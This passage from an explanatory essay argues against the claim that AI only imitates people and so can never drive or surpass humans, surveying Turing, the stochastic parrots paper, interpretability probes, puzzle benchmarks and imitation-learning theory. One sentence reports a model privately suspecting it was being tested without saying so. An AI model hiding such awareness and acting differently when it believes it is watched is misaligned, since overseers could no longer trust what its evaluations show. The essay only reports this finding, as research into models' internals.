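# Is AI only mimicry? The case against saying that self-driving cars or superintelligence will never be achieved

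## What does it mean to say that AI only imitates, and why would that rule anything out?

Many critics of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that present systems only imitate people. They say a chatbot recombines sentences that people wrote, and a self-driving car repeats manoeuvres that people made. The mimicry claim is that an AI system only reproduces patterns in human-made data, and therefore lacks some ability or can never gain it. Some people conclude that cars will never drive themselves, or that no machine will ever outthink humanity. These blanket impossibility claims cover every machine, built by any method at any time, so they go far beyond describing how today's software works.

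### How the systems learn

The mimicry claim starts from how language models are trained. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token the writer actually used. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program adjusts all the network's numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

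A model trained by next-token prediction writes by drawing a token at random according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes each answer as "some path through a branching tree of possibilities". Nearly all the ideas behind the method existed by 1999, as Aaronson points out in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024). The later additions were mostly computing power and data.

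A driving model can learn in much the same way. Engineers record what human drivers see and do, then train a network to output the driver's steering and braking for each camera image. This is imitation learning, which means training a system to output what a demonstrator would do in the same situation. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses a fixed set of recordings. Next-token prediction is the same procedure applied to text, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

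In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, a scoring rule rates the results, and the training program makes the actions that scored well more likely. Nobody has to supply an example of the right action to copy. The score can be as simple as whether a chess program won its game or whether a language model got a sum right.

Developers often combine these methods, which makes it less clear what "AI" refers to in the claim that AI only imitates. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro counts at least five things that people call an LLM, ranging from the bare network trained only to predict the next token, through versions tuned for conversation and versions with tools and memory, to whole commercial products. The mimicry claim fits the bare network most naturally. In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), Gilestro defends the intelligence of LLMs mainly at the other end of that range, so the two sides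 are sometimes talking about different systems.

### The goals, and what "never" can mean

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when it signals. "Driverless" here means Level 4 or Level 5. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set places and conditions, such as the mapped part of one city. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could. Someone who says that driverless cars will never exist may mean either level, and a fleet of Level 4 taxis would disprove the claim about Level 4 but not the claim about Level 5.

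Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is one that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of them. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is neither, because it can only play chess. Usage varies, and many writers define AGI simply as "human-level intelligence".

"It will never happen" can also mean several things. Taken literally, it means that no machine can reach the goal. Often the speaker means only that present methods cannot reach it, which is compatible with complete confidence that some other method will. Sometimes the speaker means only that it will not happen soon. Evidence for one of these claims can be worthless for another. For example, a flaw in today's language models may be a good reason to expect a delay but no reason to expect that nobody will ever get around it.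 Many critics make no forecast. They say that the system has no understanding, which is a claim about its internal workings, and leave open what it will be able to do.

### From Lovelace's engine to the stochastic parrot

The suspicion that machines only return what people put into them is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the British mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She cautioned readers against overrating the machine, and against underrating it once the first excitement had passed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

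People have disagreed ever since about how far that limit reaches. In *No Ghost in the Machine*, Halpern treats the passage as the final statement of what any computer is or can be, and takes it to mean that computers will never think. But he sets no such limit on the tasks they can perform. On his reading, computers can do everything that people know how to instruct them to do, which is why they keep astonishing us without thinking.

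The mathematician Alan Turing read Lovelace more narrowly. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed judging a machine by whether its typed conversation passes for a person's, Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that machines could think for themselves, but did not assert that none ever would. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any other digital machine, including one that originates things, if such a machine is possible. Halpern calls this reading of Lovelace "shabby" because Turing elsewhere in the paper paraphrases her as saying that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. Halpern is probably right about what Lovelace believed of the engine, but it was Halpern who extended that belief to every later machine.

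Turing also answered two stronger versions of Lovelace's remark. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked in reply who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher, or from following well-known principles. The second was that a machine can never surprise us. Turing wrote, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," and traced the objection to the mistaken assumption that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. Working out the consequences can yield something new to the person who supplied the premises. Halpern thinks surprise is too ambiguous to settle anything, because a conjuror's audience is surprised when the elephant vanishes and would be surprised again if the curtain opened and the elephant were still there. Turing himself expected critics to answer that the machine deserved no credit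 for his surprise, and said that this led back to the question of consciousness.

The same paper has a section on what Turing called arguments from various disabilities. They all have the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience or using words properly. These arguments do claim that no machine will ever do X. Turing remarked that people usually offer no support for this claim. He suggested that they have seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly, narrow and repetitive, and conclude that machines must be so. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He also noted that explaining how a machine could do X rarely wins anyone over, because the listener finds the method, whatever it is, "really rather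 base".

Lovelace's wording suits a programmer who writes out each operation, but it suits a neural network less well, because developers write a training procedure and supply data rather than writing out the network's behaviour. The complaint has therefore changed from "it only does what we order" to "it only repeats what it has read". Turing had already described this kind of repetition when he wrote that oral examinations serve to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

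Seventy years later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) made the parrot comparison famous. The paper is mainly about the social harms of large language models, but it is best remembered for defining a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) The argument was that a language pairs forms with meanings, that the training data contain only the forms, and that a model has no intention to communicate and no picture of its reader. Some experimental evidence supported this. When researchers edited test questions to remove accidental clues to the answers, they found how heavily the models of the time relied on those clues.

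Bender, Gebru and colleagues concluded that "no actual language understanding is taking place". They granted that language models had made striking gains on tests, but asked whether anyone had learned anything about building real understanding from a system that could "cheat its way through" them. They doubted the method, but their paper does not claim that machines can never understand language, or name a score that a language model could never reach.

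The linguist Emily Bender, its first author, later wrote in slides for a bioethics lecture at a Toronto children's hospital that language models "only mimic language use, without understanding" and, a few lines further down, that there are "almost no appropriate use cases for this technology" (Bender, 2023). Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, which is about what people should use the models for. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, kept the two matters separate in a 2018 book. In a line quoted in *Deep learning has given us machines with truly impressive abilities* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), Pearl grants that the machines have impressive abilities but says that they have "no intelligence".

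Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a different complaint. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that language models are "about mimicking people, doing what people say you should do". He argued that a model can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen in the world if it acts, and that it does not change when something unexpected happens. He also argued that it has no goal beyond matching the text, so during training the only thing that makes one continuation better than another is that a person wrote it. Patel objected that developers were already using reinforcement learning to give language models goals, such as solving olympiad problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, closer to calculation than to learning how the physical world behaves.

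Sutton insists that his verdict is only "not by this method". Later in the same conversation, he says of humanity's researchers, "We will reach superintelligence", so citing him as a witness that machines will never surpass people misrepresents his view. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he now puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

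The computer scientist Peter Denning comes much closer to a true "never". His book *Turing's Mistake* (2026) concerns tacit knowledge, meaning what people know but cannot put into words: common sense, bodily skill, the feel of a social situation. A violinist, for example, can play beautifully and still be unable to tell a pupil how. Denning argues that computers work only on what someone has encoded, and that nobody knows how to encode tacit knowledge. According to the publisher's description, such knowledge "can never be known by machines", but the seekers of AGI "have a long wait ahead", which is a much milder forecast. The headline of Taylor & Francis' *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* is also qualified by "may". Denning says without qualification that language models "only manipulate words" and that making them larger will not give them the embodied knowledge he calls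 culture.

### The argument in steps

Few of these writers set out the whole route from imitation to impossibility. Put together from its usual parts, it runs:

1. Developers trained the system to copy what people wrote or did.
2. A copier cannot do better than its sources, and cannot cope with situations that its sources do not cover.
3. Reaching the goal requires doing better than people, or coping with new situations.
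4. So no machine will ever reach the goal.

The two halves of step 2 matter for different goals. A driverless car would be useful even if it drove only as well as a steady, average human, so the worry is that it will meet a situation nobody has recorded. Turing gave a small example in 1950. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but the rule doesn't settle what to do if a fault lights both at once. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every such case. For superintelligence, the other half matters more, because exceeding the best people is part of the definition.

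Steps 1 to 3, if all true, show that a particular system with particular training will fall short, but step 4 is about every system anyone will ever build. Step 4 follows only if nobody ever uses another method, an assumption that the usual statement of the argument leaves out. Sutton accepts something close to the first three steps for language models but rejects the fourth, because he has another method in mind. Denning in effect defends the missing assumption by arguing that any digital machine must run into the same difficulty over encoding, and the philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have tried to defend it with mathematics.

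### Capability and understanding

Capability is what a system can reliably do, whether or not it understands anything or is conscious. Aaronson calls the question of what AI will do "logically distinct" from whether it will ever truly think, and notes that a person can answer yes to either and no to the other. He mocks confusing the two as "justaism". Philosophers have argued about this since John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Gilestro likewise allows that a sceptic may reasonably accept that a machine can solve problems but deny that it understands. Turing thought consciousness was mysterious, but that he could answer his own question without solving the mystery.

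In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He said Anthropic's models had produced the proof as 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026) titled his post on the news *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, then had to add a note for readers who missed the irony and scolded him for belittling the machines. De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof ought to give people insight, and that this one gives none. Their objection is about what human readers understand, which is a separate question from whether the machine understands anything. Neither question bears on whether the models can produce code that passes the checker.

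From here on, the question is what AI systems can do. If a car carries passengers across a city with nobody at the wheel, it has driven itself, whether or not it understands traffic. Understanding still matters when someone argues that the lack of it will make a system fail at a particular task, because that is a claim about performance that people can test. Bender, Gebru and colleagues made this kind of argument when they pointed to the edited test questions.

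## Does the way a system was made settle what it can do?

The simplest argument that AI is only mimicry, which requires no experiment, is that developers train language models to predict text, so everything the models do is text prediction, and text prediction is neither reasoning nor planning. Because the question is about capability, "reasoning" here means getting right answers that depend on several linked steps, and "planning" means finding a series of actions that reaches a goal.

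The premise is only partly true today, because developers also train most language models with reinforcement learning. Even if it were wholly true, the conclusion would need a further argument.

### "Just" a next-token predictor

Aaronson's word "justaism" comes from the way people usually state the argument. GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, function approximator or giant autocomplete, so the idea of AI overtaking people is "justa" fantasy. A commenter on his blog once told him that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and only seems to learn. Aaronson answered that, in that case, it would only seem to change civilisation. This reply works against a claimed difference that never shows in behaviour, but not against a critic who names a task at which the system will fail.

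*A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) argues that a simple training target does not imply a simple system. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, so by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers", yet people can do algebra. Hussain, Mata and Wulff admit that the analogy is loose, because our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than the text of the internet, and competition for resources may have favoured thinking in a way that predicting text does not. They reply that text prediction favours thinking in its own way, because people write for reasons, and a model that can work out what a writer is trying to do will predict the writer's next words better.

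Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A reader commenting on Aaronson's *I Had A Dream* gave the example of someone who multiplies two large prime numbers, then writes down the product followed by the two primes. The writer only had to do one multiplication, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which is far more work. So training a model to predict text can reward more skill than the writer needed. Training may not produce that skill, though, since a model can predict most text very well without factoring anything.

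In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says the argument confuses how a system learns with how it then does a task. He draws on predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience on which the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. On that theory, a child learns to add partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Prediction shaped the child's method, but a child doing a sum is doing ordinary arithmetic, not thinking about the teacher's next word. Alexander thinks the same is true of a language model, so people and models both learn by prediction, but neither is merely predicting when doing a sum. Not every neuroscientist accepts predictive coding as an account of the whole brain, and Alexander calls the parallel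 close rather than exact. His main point doesn't depend on the parallel with the brain, because it requires only a distinction between what a learning process rewards and what the resulting system does.

This shows that the inference is invalid, but its conclusion may still be true, and how a system was made can still be relevant to what it can do. Early chatbots often said that "strawberry" contains two r's, partly because a model receives words in multi-letter pieces and has no direct access to the letters. This is a good argument from how a system was made because the mechanism and the task are specific, and anyone can check the result. Hussain and colleagues exempt work of this kind from their criticism, such as the finding that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They also exempt Searle and Bender, who at least say what they think is missing.

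### The mimicry trap

Gilestro argues that the argument persists, despite being so easy to fault, because it often works as a rule for classifying evidence rather than as a prediction. What he calls the mimicry trap has three elements. A person is already committed to the view that some kind of being lacks an ability. The being then does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else. The person keeps the original view by reclassifying the performance as imitation. Each element can be reasonable alone, but they become a trap when no possible performance could change the person's mind.

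Two of Gilestro's examples have nothing to do with computers. In 1772 eighteen prominent Bostonians examined Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved young woman, because printers did not believe that an African could have written her poems. They signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of the arguments, not the moral situations. The other example comes from his own field, insect behaviour. Bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. They then rolled whichever ball was closest, whereas a pure copier would have rolled the more distant one they had seen the other bee move.

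Gilestro proposes seven tests for spotting the trap. He thinks failing any one of three shows that a critic has fallen into it: they cannot say what evidence would change their mind, they claim the system lacks a quality that nobody could observe, or they judge it by what it is rather than what it does. The other four are warning signs that matter only as a pattern: judging machines by a stricter standard than people, moving the bar once a system has cleared it, dismissing a result because of the mechanism behind it, and treating learning from examples as disqualifying. To illustrate the double standard, he cites a 2025 experiment in which six language models rated the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. The experimenters described the models' success as an "illusion of knowledge".

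Above all, he demands that sceptics say at what point, if models keep improving at new tasks until they match or beat human experts, they would concede that the models are no longer just mimicking. Their answer has to be a test that somebody could run and that would also count for a person or an animal, and they have to fix it before the results arrive.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi is Gilestro's main example of someone who has not met the demand. Floridi holds that intelligence requires working with meanings and that language models work only with the form of a text, so they have no intelligence. If the claim about form is part of the description of a language model, nothing a model does could count as evidence for or against it. Gilestro says he would withdraw this criticism if Floridi gave a test for when a system is working with meanings.

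One weakness of this diagnosis is that what a thing is does sometimes settle what it can do. Physics rules out all perpetual motion machines, so nobody has to test each new one, and a claim that no digital computer can do something might in principle rest on an equally general proof. Calling such a claim a trap does not refute it, and somebody still has to check the premises. Gilestro accepts that the demand for advance commitments also applies to enthusiasts, and suggests asking which failures should lower people's estimate of a system.

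### The room and the table

John Searle's Chinese Room and a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block often come up in this debate. In 1981 Block imagined a machine with a stored reply to every possible conversation, which could pass Turing's test without thinking. The usual answer to Searle is that understanding may belong to the whole room rather than to the man in it, and Gilestro adds that no single neuron or brain region understands language either. Whether or not such systems understand anything, both thought experiments assume that they answer well, so neither is an argument against their capability.

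In practice, a language model could not be a table like the one in Block's machine, because the table would be too large. Suppose that at each point in a 100-word message, only ten different words could sensibly come next. There would then be 10^100 possible messages, and the table would need an entry for each. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even with one entry on every atom, the table would fill 10^20 universes. With only five choices per word, a 115-word message would still have more possible versions than there are atoms, and real conversations run to thousands of words.

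No working system holds open-ended conversations by looking them up. A language model could not store even its own training text. Gilestro gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, which fills about 140 gigabytes. Its training text came to somewhere between 4,000 and 15,000 gigabytes, about 30 to 100 times the size of the model.

A system can work without a table of conversations and still not understand language. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, had no such table and could reply to any sentence by matching keywords to a few templates. A file-compression program also shrinks text without understanding it. And a model too small to store everything can still store many famous passages and exam questions. In the dream that gave Aaronson's post its title, a fellow professor tells him that developers "slice up and statistically recombine your giant lookup table" to disguise what they are doing. The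 arithmetic does not refute her claim, because recombining can mean anything from pasting phrases together to carrying out a calculation. Researchers have to look inside a model or test it on problems it cannot have seen to find out which it is doing.

### What researchers have found inside

The best-known early study used Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact from the numbers inside a network. As Gilestro recounts, the probe recovered the position of the discs. In 2024 Adam Karvonen did the same with a chess model of 50 million adjustable numbers, trained only on written game records. His probes recovered the position, whether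 a king was in check and which pieces could not safely move. They also recovered an estimate of the players' skill, which Karvonen could alter from outside.

Other researchers have found procedures as well as facts inside networks. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorised answers, but later in training it switched to a general method that treats numbers as angles and combines them with trigonometry. Evidence that a network has memorised answers therefore does not rule out that it can learn to calculate them.

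Research on large commercial models is less complete but supports the same conclusion. In 2025 a team at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which is ordinary next-token prediction, since a line break is a token. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the model represents the number of characters used so far as a position along a spiral curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line length by an operation that amounts to rotating the curve. Nobody designed this method. In 2026 Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a system to describe a model's internal states in English. When they changed those states in line with the descriptions, the model's behaviour changed as they expected. In some descriptions, the model suspected it was being tested, though it had written nothing of the kind.

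A probe on its own shows only that a model contains information, which the model might never use. Experiments in which researchers change an internal state and see the behaviour change are therefore stronger evidence. Gilestro, who relies on this work, grants that its methods are new and contested. Still, the work rules out the idea that these models contain only statistics about which words appear near each other.

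### Predicting orbits without gravity

Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from a model trained to predict the motion of planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict planets' positions also learns the laws behind their motion. They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in solar systems it hadn't seen.

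Next the researchers trained the network a little further, on a small set of examples, to output the force of gravity on each planet, a different task that depends on the same physics. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's answers were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best summarised its answers, they got nonsense, such as a force that depends on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. They also got a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems. A comparison system that directly received the masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

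The same researchers revisited Othello and found why a probe can overstate what a model has learned. They trained several models to predict moves, then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The models had recovered "enough of" the board to predict moves. This limits what anyone can conclude from the earlier Othello study more than it contradicts it.

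The orbit network was small and was trained only on coordinates. A light planet's path also hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the network had little chance to learn that mass, which is one of the quantities in the force law. The missing mass can't fully explain the failure, though, because the orbits still reflected the inverse square of the distance. In other work that Vafa and colleagues cite, researchers recovered Newton's law from a network trained on orbits after building more structure into it. The failure is therefore specific to a particular kind of network and training. Still, it is a serious warning that excellent prediction on one task can come from rules of thumb that are useless for the next.

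### Puzzles that get longer

A month before that study came out, a group at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), whose results newspapers took as proof that AI cannot think. The group tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

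Every model did well on small puzzles but solved almost none beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote out less reasoning, even though they were well below their length limit. Including the solution method in the instructions did not help. The failures were also uneven, which suggests copying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four in River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people under rules about who may be left with whom. The researchers suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seldom encountered them in training.

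A reply came within days, most of it written by the model Claude Opus. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat that the Apple group used, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that can't be solved. For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen asked models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. This is weak evidence against copying, because he ran only a few trials and the program appears in many textbooks. He also objected that the full list of moves was too long to write out, but that doesn't fully explain the failures, since by his own estimate the models had room for about 12 disks and most of them collapsed before 9. He thinks they stopped before they ran out of room, and one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

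His most useful point is that small error rates compound. If a model gets each token right 99.99% of the time, its chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. At 99.9%, the chance is below one in 20,000. So if one mistake spoils the answer, we should expect a sudden collapse even from a system that has learned the method and makes only rare, random mistakes.

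Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that each side had been partly right. When given only solvable cases of the river-crossing puzzle, the model solved some with as many as 100 pairs. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a small boat, so very few sequences of moves work. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model still failed at around 8 disks even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so output length cannot explain that failure.

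By November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, a group led from Cognizant AI Lab, had completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without error. As they describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), they made a fresh request to a language model for each move, discarded badly formed answers, and repeated the request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and there is only one rival answer, the vote picks the right one with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). For *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, the error rate is roughly one in a hundred million moves. Fairly small models were good enough. But the researchers had supplied the division into steps, so the experiment shows that a system can carry out a very long plan, not whether it could have found the plan itself.

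### Tests that the model has already seen

The other main reason to suspect copying is contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers end up in the training data. A student who has seen the exam paper can get full marks without knowing the subject. Shojaee and colleagues noticed a possible case in a mathematics competition for American school students. People scored higher on the 2025 papers than on the 2024 ones, but models scored lower. In another experiment, researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could fill it in, which is hard to do without having seen the question before.

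The most prominent recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that developers had used to advertise nearly every leading model, with top scores near 80%. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, write that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

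Bad tests make models look worse than they are, and memorised solutions make them look better. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing. A replacement, SWE-bench Pro, drew partly on private code that models could not have seen, and leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out. Landgrebe and Smith call the contrast striking, but they concede that the new problems were also longer and harder by design. They then treat good benchmark results in general as a product of contamination, which is more than their evidence supports. They put it better elsewhere in the paper, where they say that contamination can rarely be ruled out, so a score is weaker evidence of ability than it looks.

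Researchers can guard against contamination by writing questions after a model's training has ended, keeping the answers private, or generating problems at random. Gilestro objects only to people who cite contamination against every result, whatever the precautions, because human experts also learned from worked examples. The contamination objection is weakest when nobody had an answer to leak, as with the open mathematical problems that AI systems have recently solved.

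### New problems

Researchers have since run tests that are harder to pass from memory. One tested planning, which several specialists had said was beyond language models. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle in which a planner rebuilds towers of blocks, moving one block at a time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced the shortest possible plan for some puzzles with more than 100 blocks to place. LAMA, a respected conventional planning program, had difficulty at about 25 blocks.

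Descriptions of the classic blocks puzzle are surely in the training data, so the researchers rewrote it as an abstract problem about a network of linked points, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini still found shortest plans, but it began to fail occasionally at about 90 target blocks and consistently after 150. When two target blocks shared a tower and got in each other's way, its plans were 25–35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and his co-authors work at Google DeepMind, which made the model, but a separate program checked every plan. A system that can do this is planning, at least in the sense that matters for capability, though it tends to use one method and plans less efficiently when that method does not fit.

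*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. All the models still failed once the puzzles got hard enough, but the stronger ones failed later. On most of the puzzles, GPT-5 Pro was reliable up to the fifth or sixth level, whereas older and weaker models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed between the first and third.

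The cleanest experiment on new problems uses formulas that a computer makes up at random. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built each formula from a long series of terms that act on strings of zeros and ones. They gave a model the first few terms and examples of the formula's output, then asked for the next term. The formula is almost certainly not in the training data, and the model needs both the earlier terms and the examples to find the answer. Each new term takes the same kind of reasoning to find, but the model has more earlier terms to account for. Without tools, models got steadily worse as the series grew, until they almost never succeeded, and small models failed sooner than large ones. When the models could write and run a program, their performance did not collapse in this way.

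*Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best models can follow a chain of about five or six facts when they have to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. They need to write out their steps to follow longer chains. People also need written steps for some problems, and few can multiply 347 by 892 in their heads, but nobody concludes from this that people only imitate arithmetic.

### What is left of the objection

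The weakest argument is that a model cannot plan simply because it was trained to predict text. That conclusion never followed from the premise, and Gemini's plans now contradict it. The claim that a model lacks an inner quality nobody could observe has not been refuted, but it implies no limit on what the model can do.

Three narrower objections are much stronger. First, a language model working alone becomes unreliable as the number of dependent steps grows. This limits the model more than it limits a product built around it, since voting, written notes and computer programs all allow more steps before failure. Second, the orbit study supports the worry that a system may perform very well on the task it trained for and badly on a closely related one, and that nobody can tell this from the original score. Third, contamination is a good reason to distrust any particular result on a public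 test until someone has repeated it with new questions.

Gilestro himself lists seven objections that he thinks a careful sceptic can still hold. He leaves aside two that concern what a model's words can mean: that it has no body and that it takes no part in social life. He considers three more relevant and unsettled: that a model's symbols have no link to perception and action, that it does not recognise rules of correct speech as rules, and that training on human writing may produce a simulator of conversation rather than a participant in it. He thinks the last two, that a model has no goals of its own and that tests reward fluency, are partly right about today's systems and methods. The objection about perception and action matters most for capability. If it is correct, models should do badly wherever success depends on things that people rarely write down, which can be tested with robots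 and cars.

None of this evidence shows how capable a system that learns by imitation can become. A model may well calculate its answers rather than recite them and still do no better than the people whose work it learned from.

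## Can a system trained only to copy people outperform them?

The second step of the impossibility argument is that a system that copies cannot do better than its sources. A fair test of this claim must use only systems that learned by imitation, such as a language model trained to predict the next token, with no reinforcement learning.

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Cunningham (2023) distinguishes four meanings of "better than people". A machine may make smaller errors than a typical person. It may beat the average of everybody's answers, which is often far more accurate than a typical answer. It may beat the best single person, or it may beat whoever is best at each individual question. A superintelligence would need to do the last of these by a wide margin on nearly every mental task.

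### Why a faithful copy cannot win

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the contest with the best single person an exact definition. Suppose that *k* experts supply the training data. In a situation *x*, such as a chess position, expert *i* chooses action *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*), and each action earns some reward. An expert's score *R*(*f*ᵢ) is the average reward over all the test situations. Transcendence means that a model trained only on the experts' choices scores higher than the best of them:

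*R*(model) > max *R*(*f*ᵢ)

In the simplest case, every expert contributes equally often in every situation, so the training data follow the average of the experts' probabilities, (*f*₁ + … + *f*ₖ)/*k*. The −log *p* penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the data, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training ends at exactly this mixture. The mixture's score is the average of the experts' scores, so a model that samples faithfully from it can't beat the best expert.

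This is the true part of the idea that a system that copies cannot outperform its sources. But the proof applies to a model that chooses its actions at random in the proportions it learned, and people can use a model in other ways.

### Taking the most likely move

Developers control the randomness of a model's choices with a setting called temperature, τ. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. As τ approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the most likely option.

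Suppose a position has five possible moves, and every expert picks the best move 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time. A faithful copy also picks the best move 60% of the time. At a temperature of τ = 0.5, the best move's share rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%. As τ approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, so the copy plays this position almost perfectly, although it learned from players who get it wrong 40% of the time.

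Choosing the most likely move amounts to taking a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature produces transcendence whenever playing the winning move scores better than the best expert does. This happens with a single expert who errs at random, as in the example, and with a group whose members each play well in some situations and randomly in the rest.

The vote can also make things worse. Suppose that in another position experts choose the same tempting blunder 60% of the time and the best move 40% of the time. A faithful copy plays the best move 40% of the time, but a copy that always takes the most likely move never plays it. If a fraction *s* of all positions are the easier kind, where each expert finds the best move 60% of the time, and the rest contain the shared blunder, the voting copy finds the best move in a fraction *s* of positions, while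 each expert finds it in 0.4 + 0.2*s*. The vote helps only if *s* is above one half. Voting removes mistakes that differ from person to person but repeats the most common ones every time, so we should expect a model that imitates people to keep their popular misconceptions.

### Chess from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory using games from a database of about a billion played by people on the website Lichess. They trained networks of 50 million adjustable numbers to continue written game records. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The researchers did not give the networks the rules of chess, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and forfeited a game if it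 failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.
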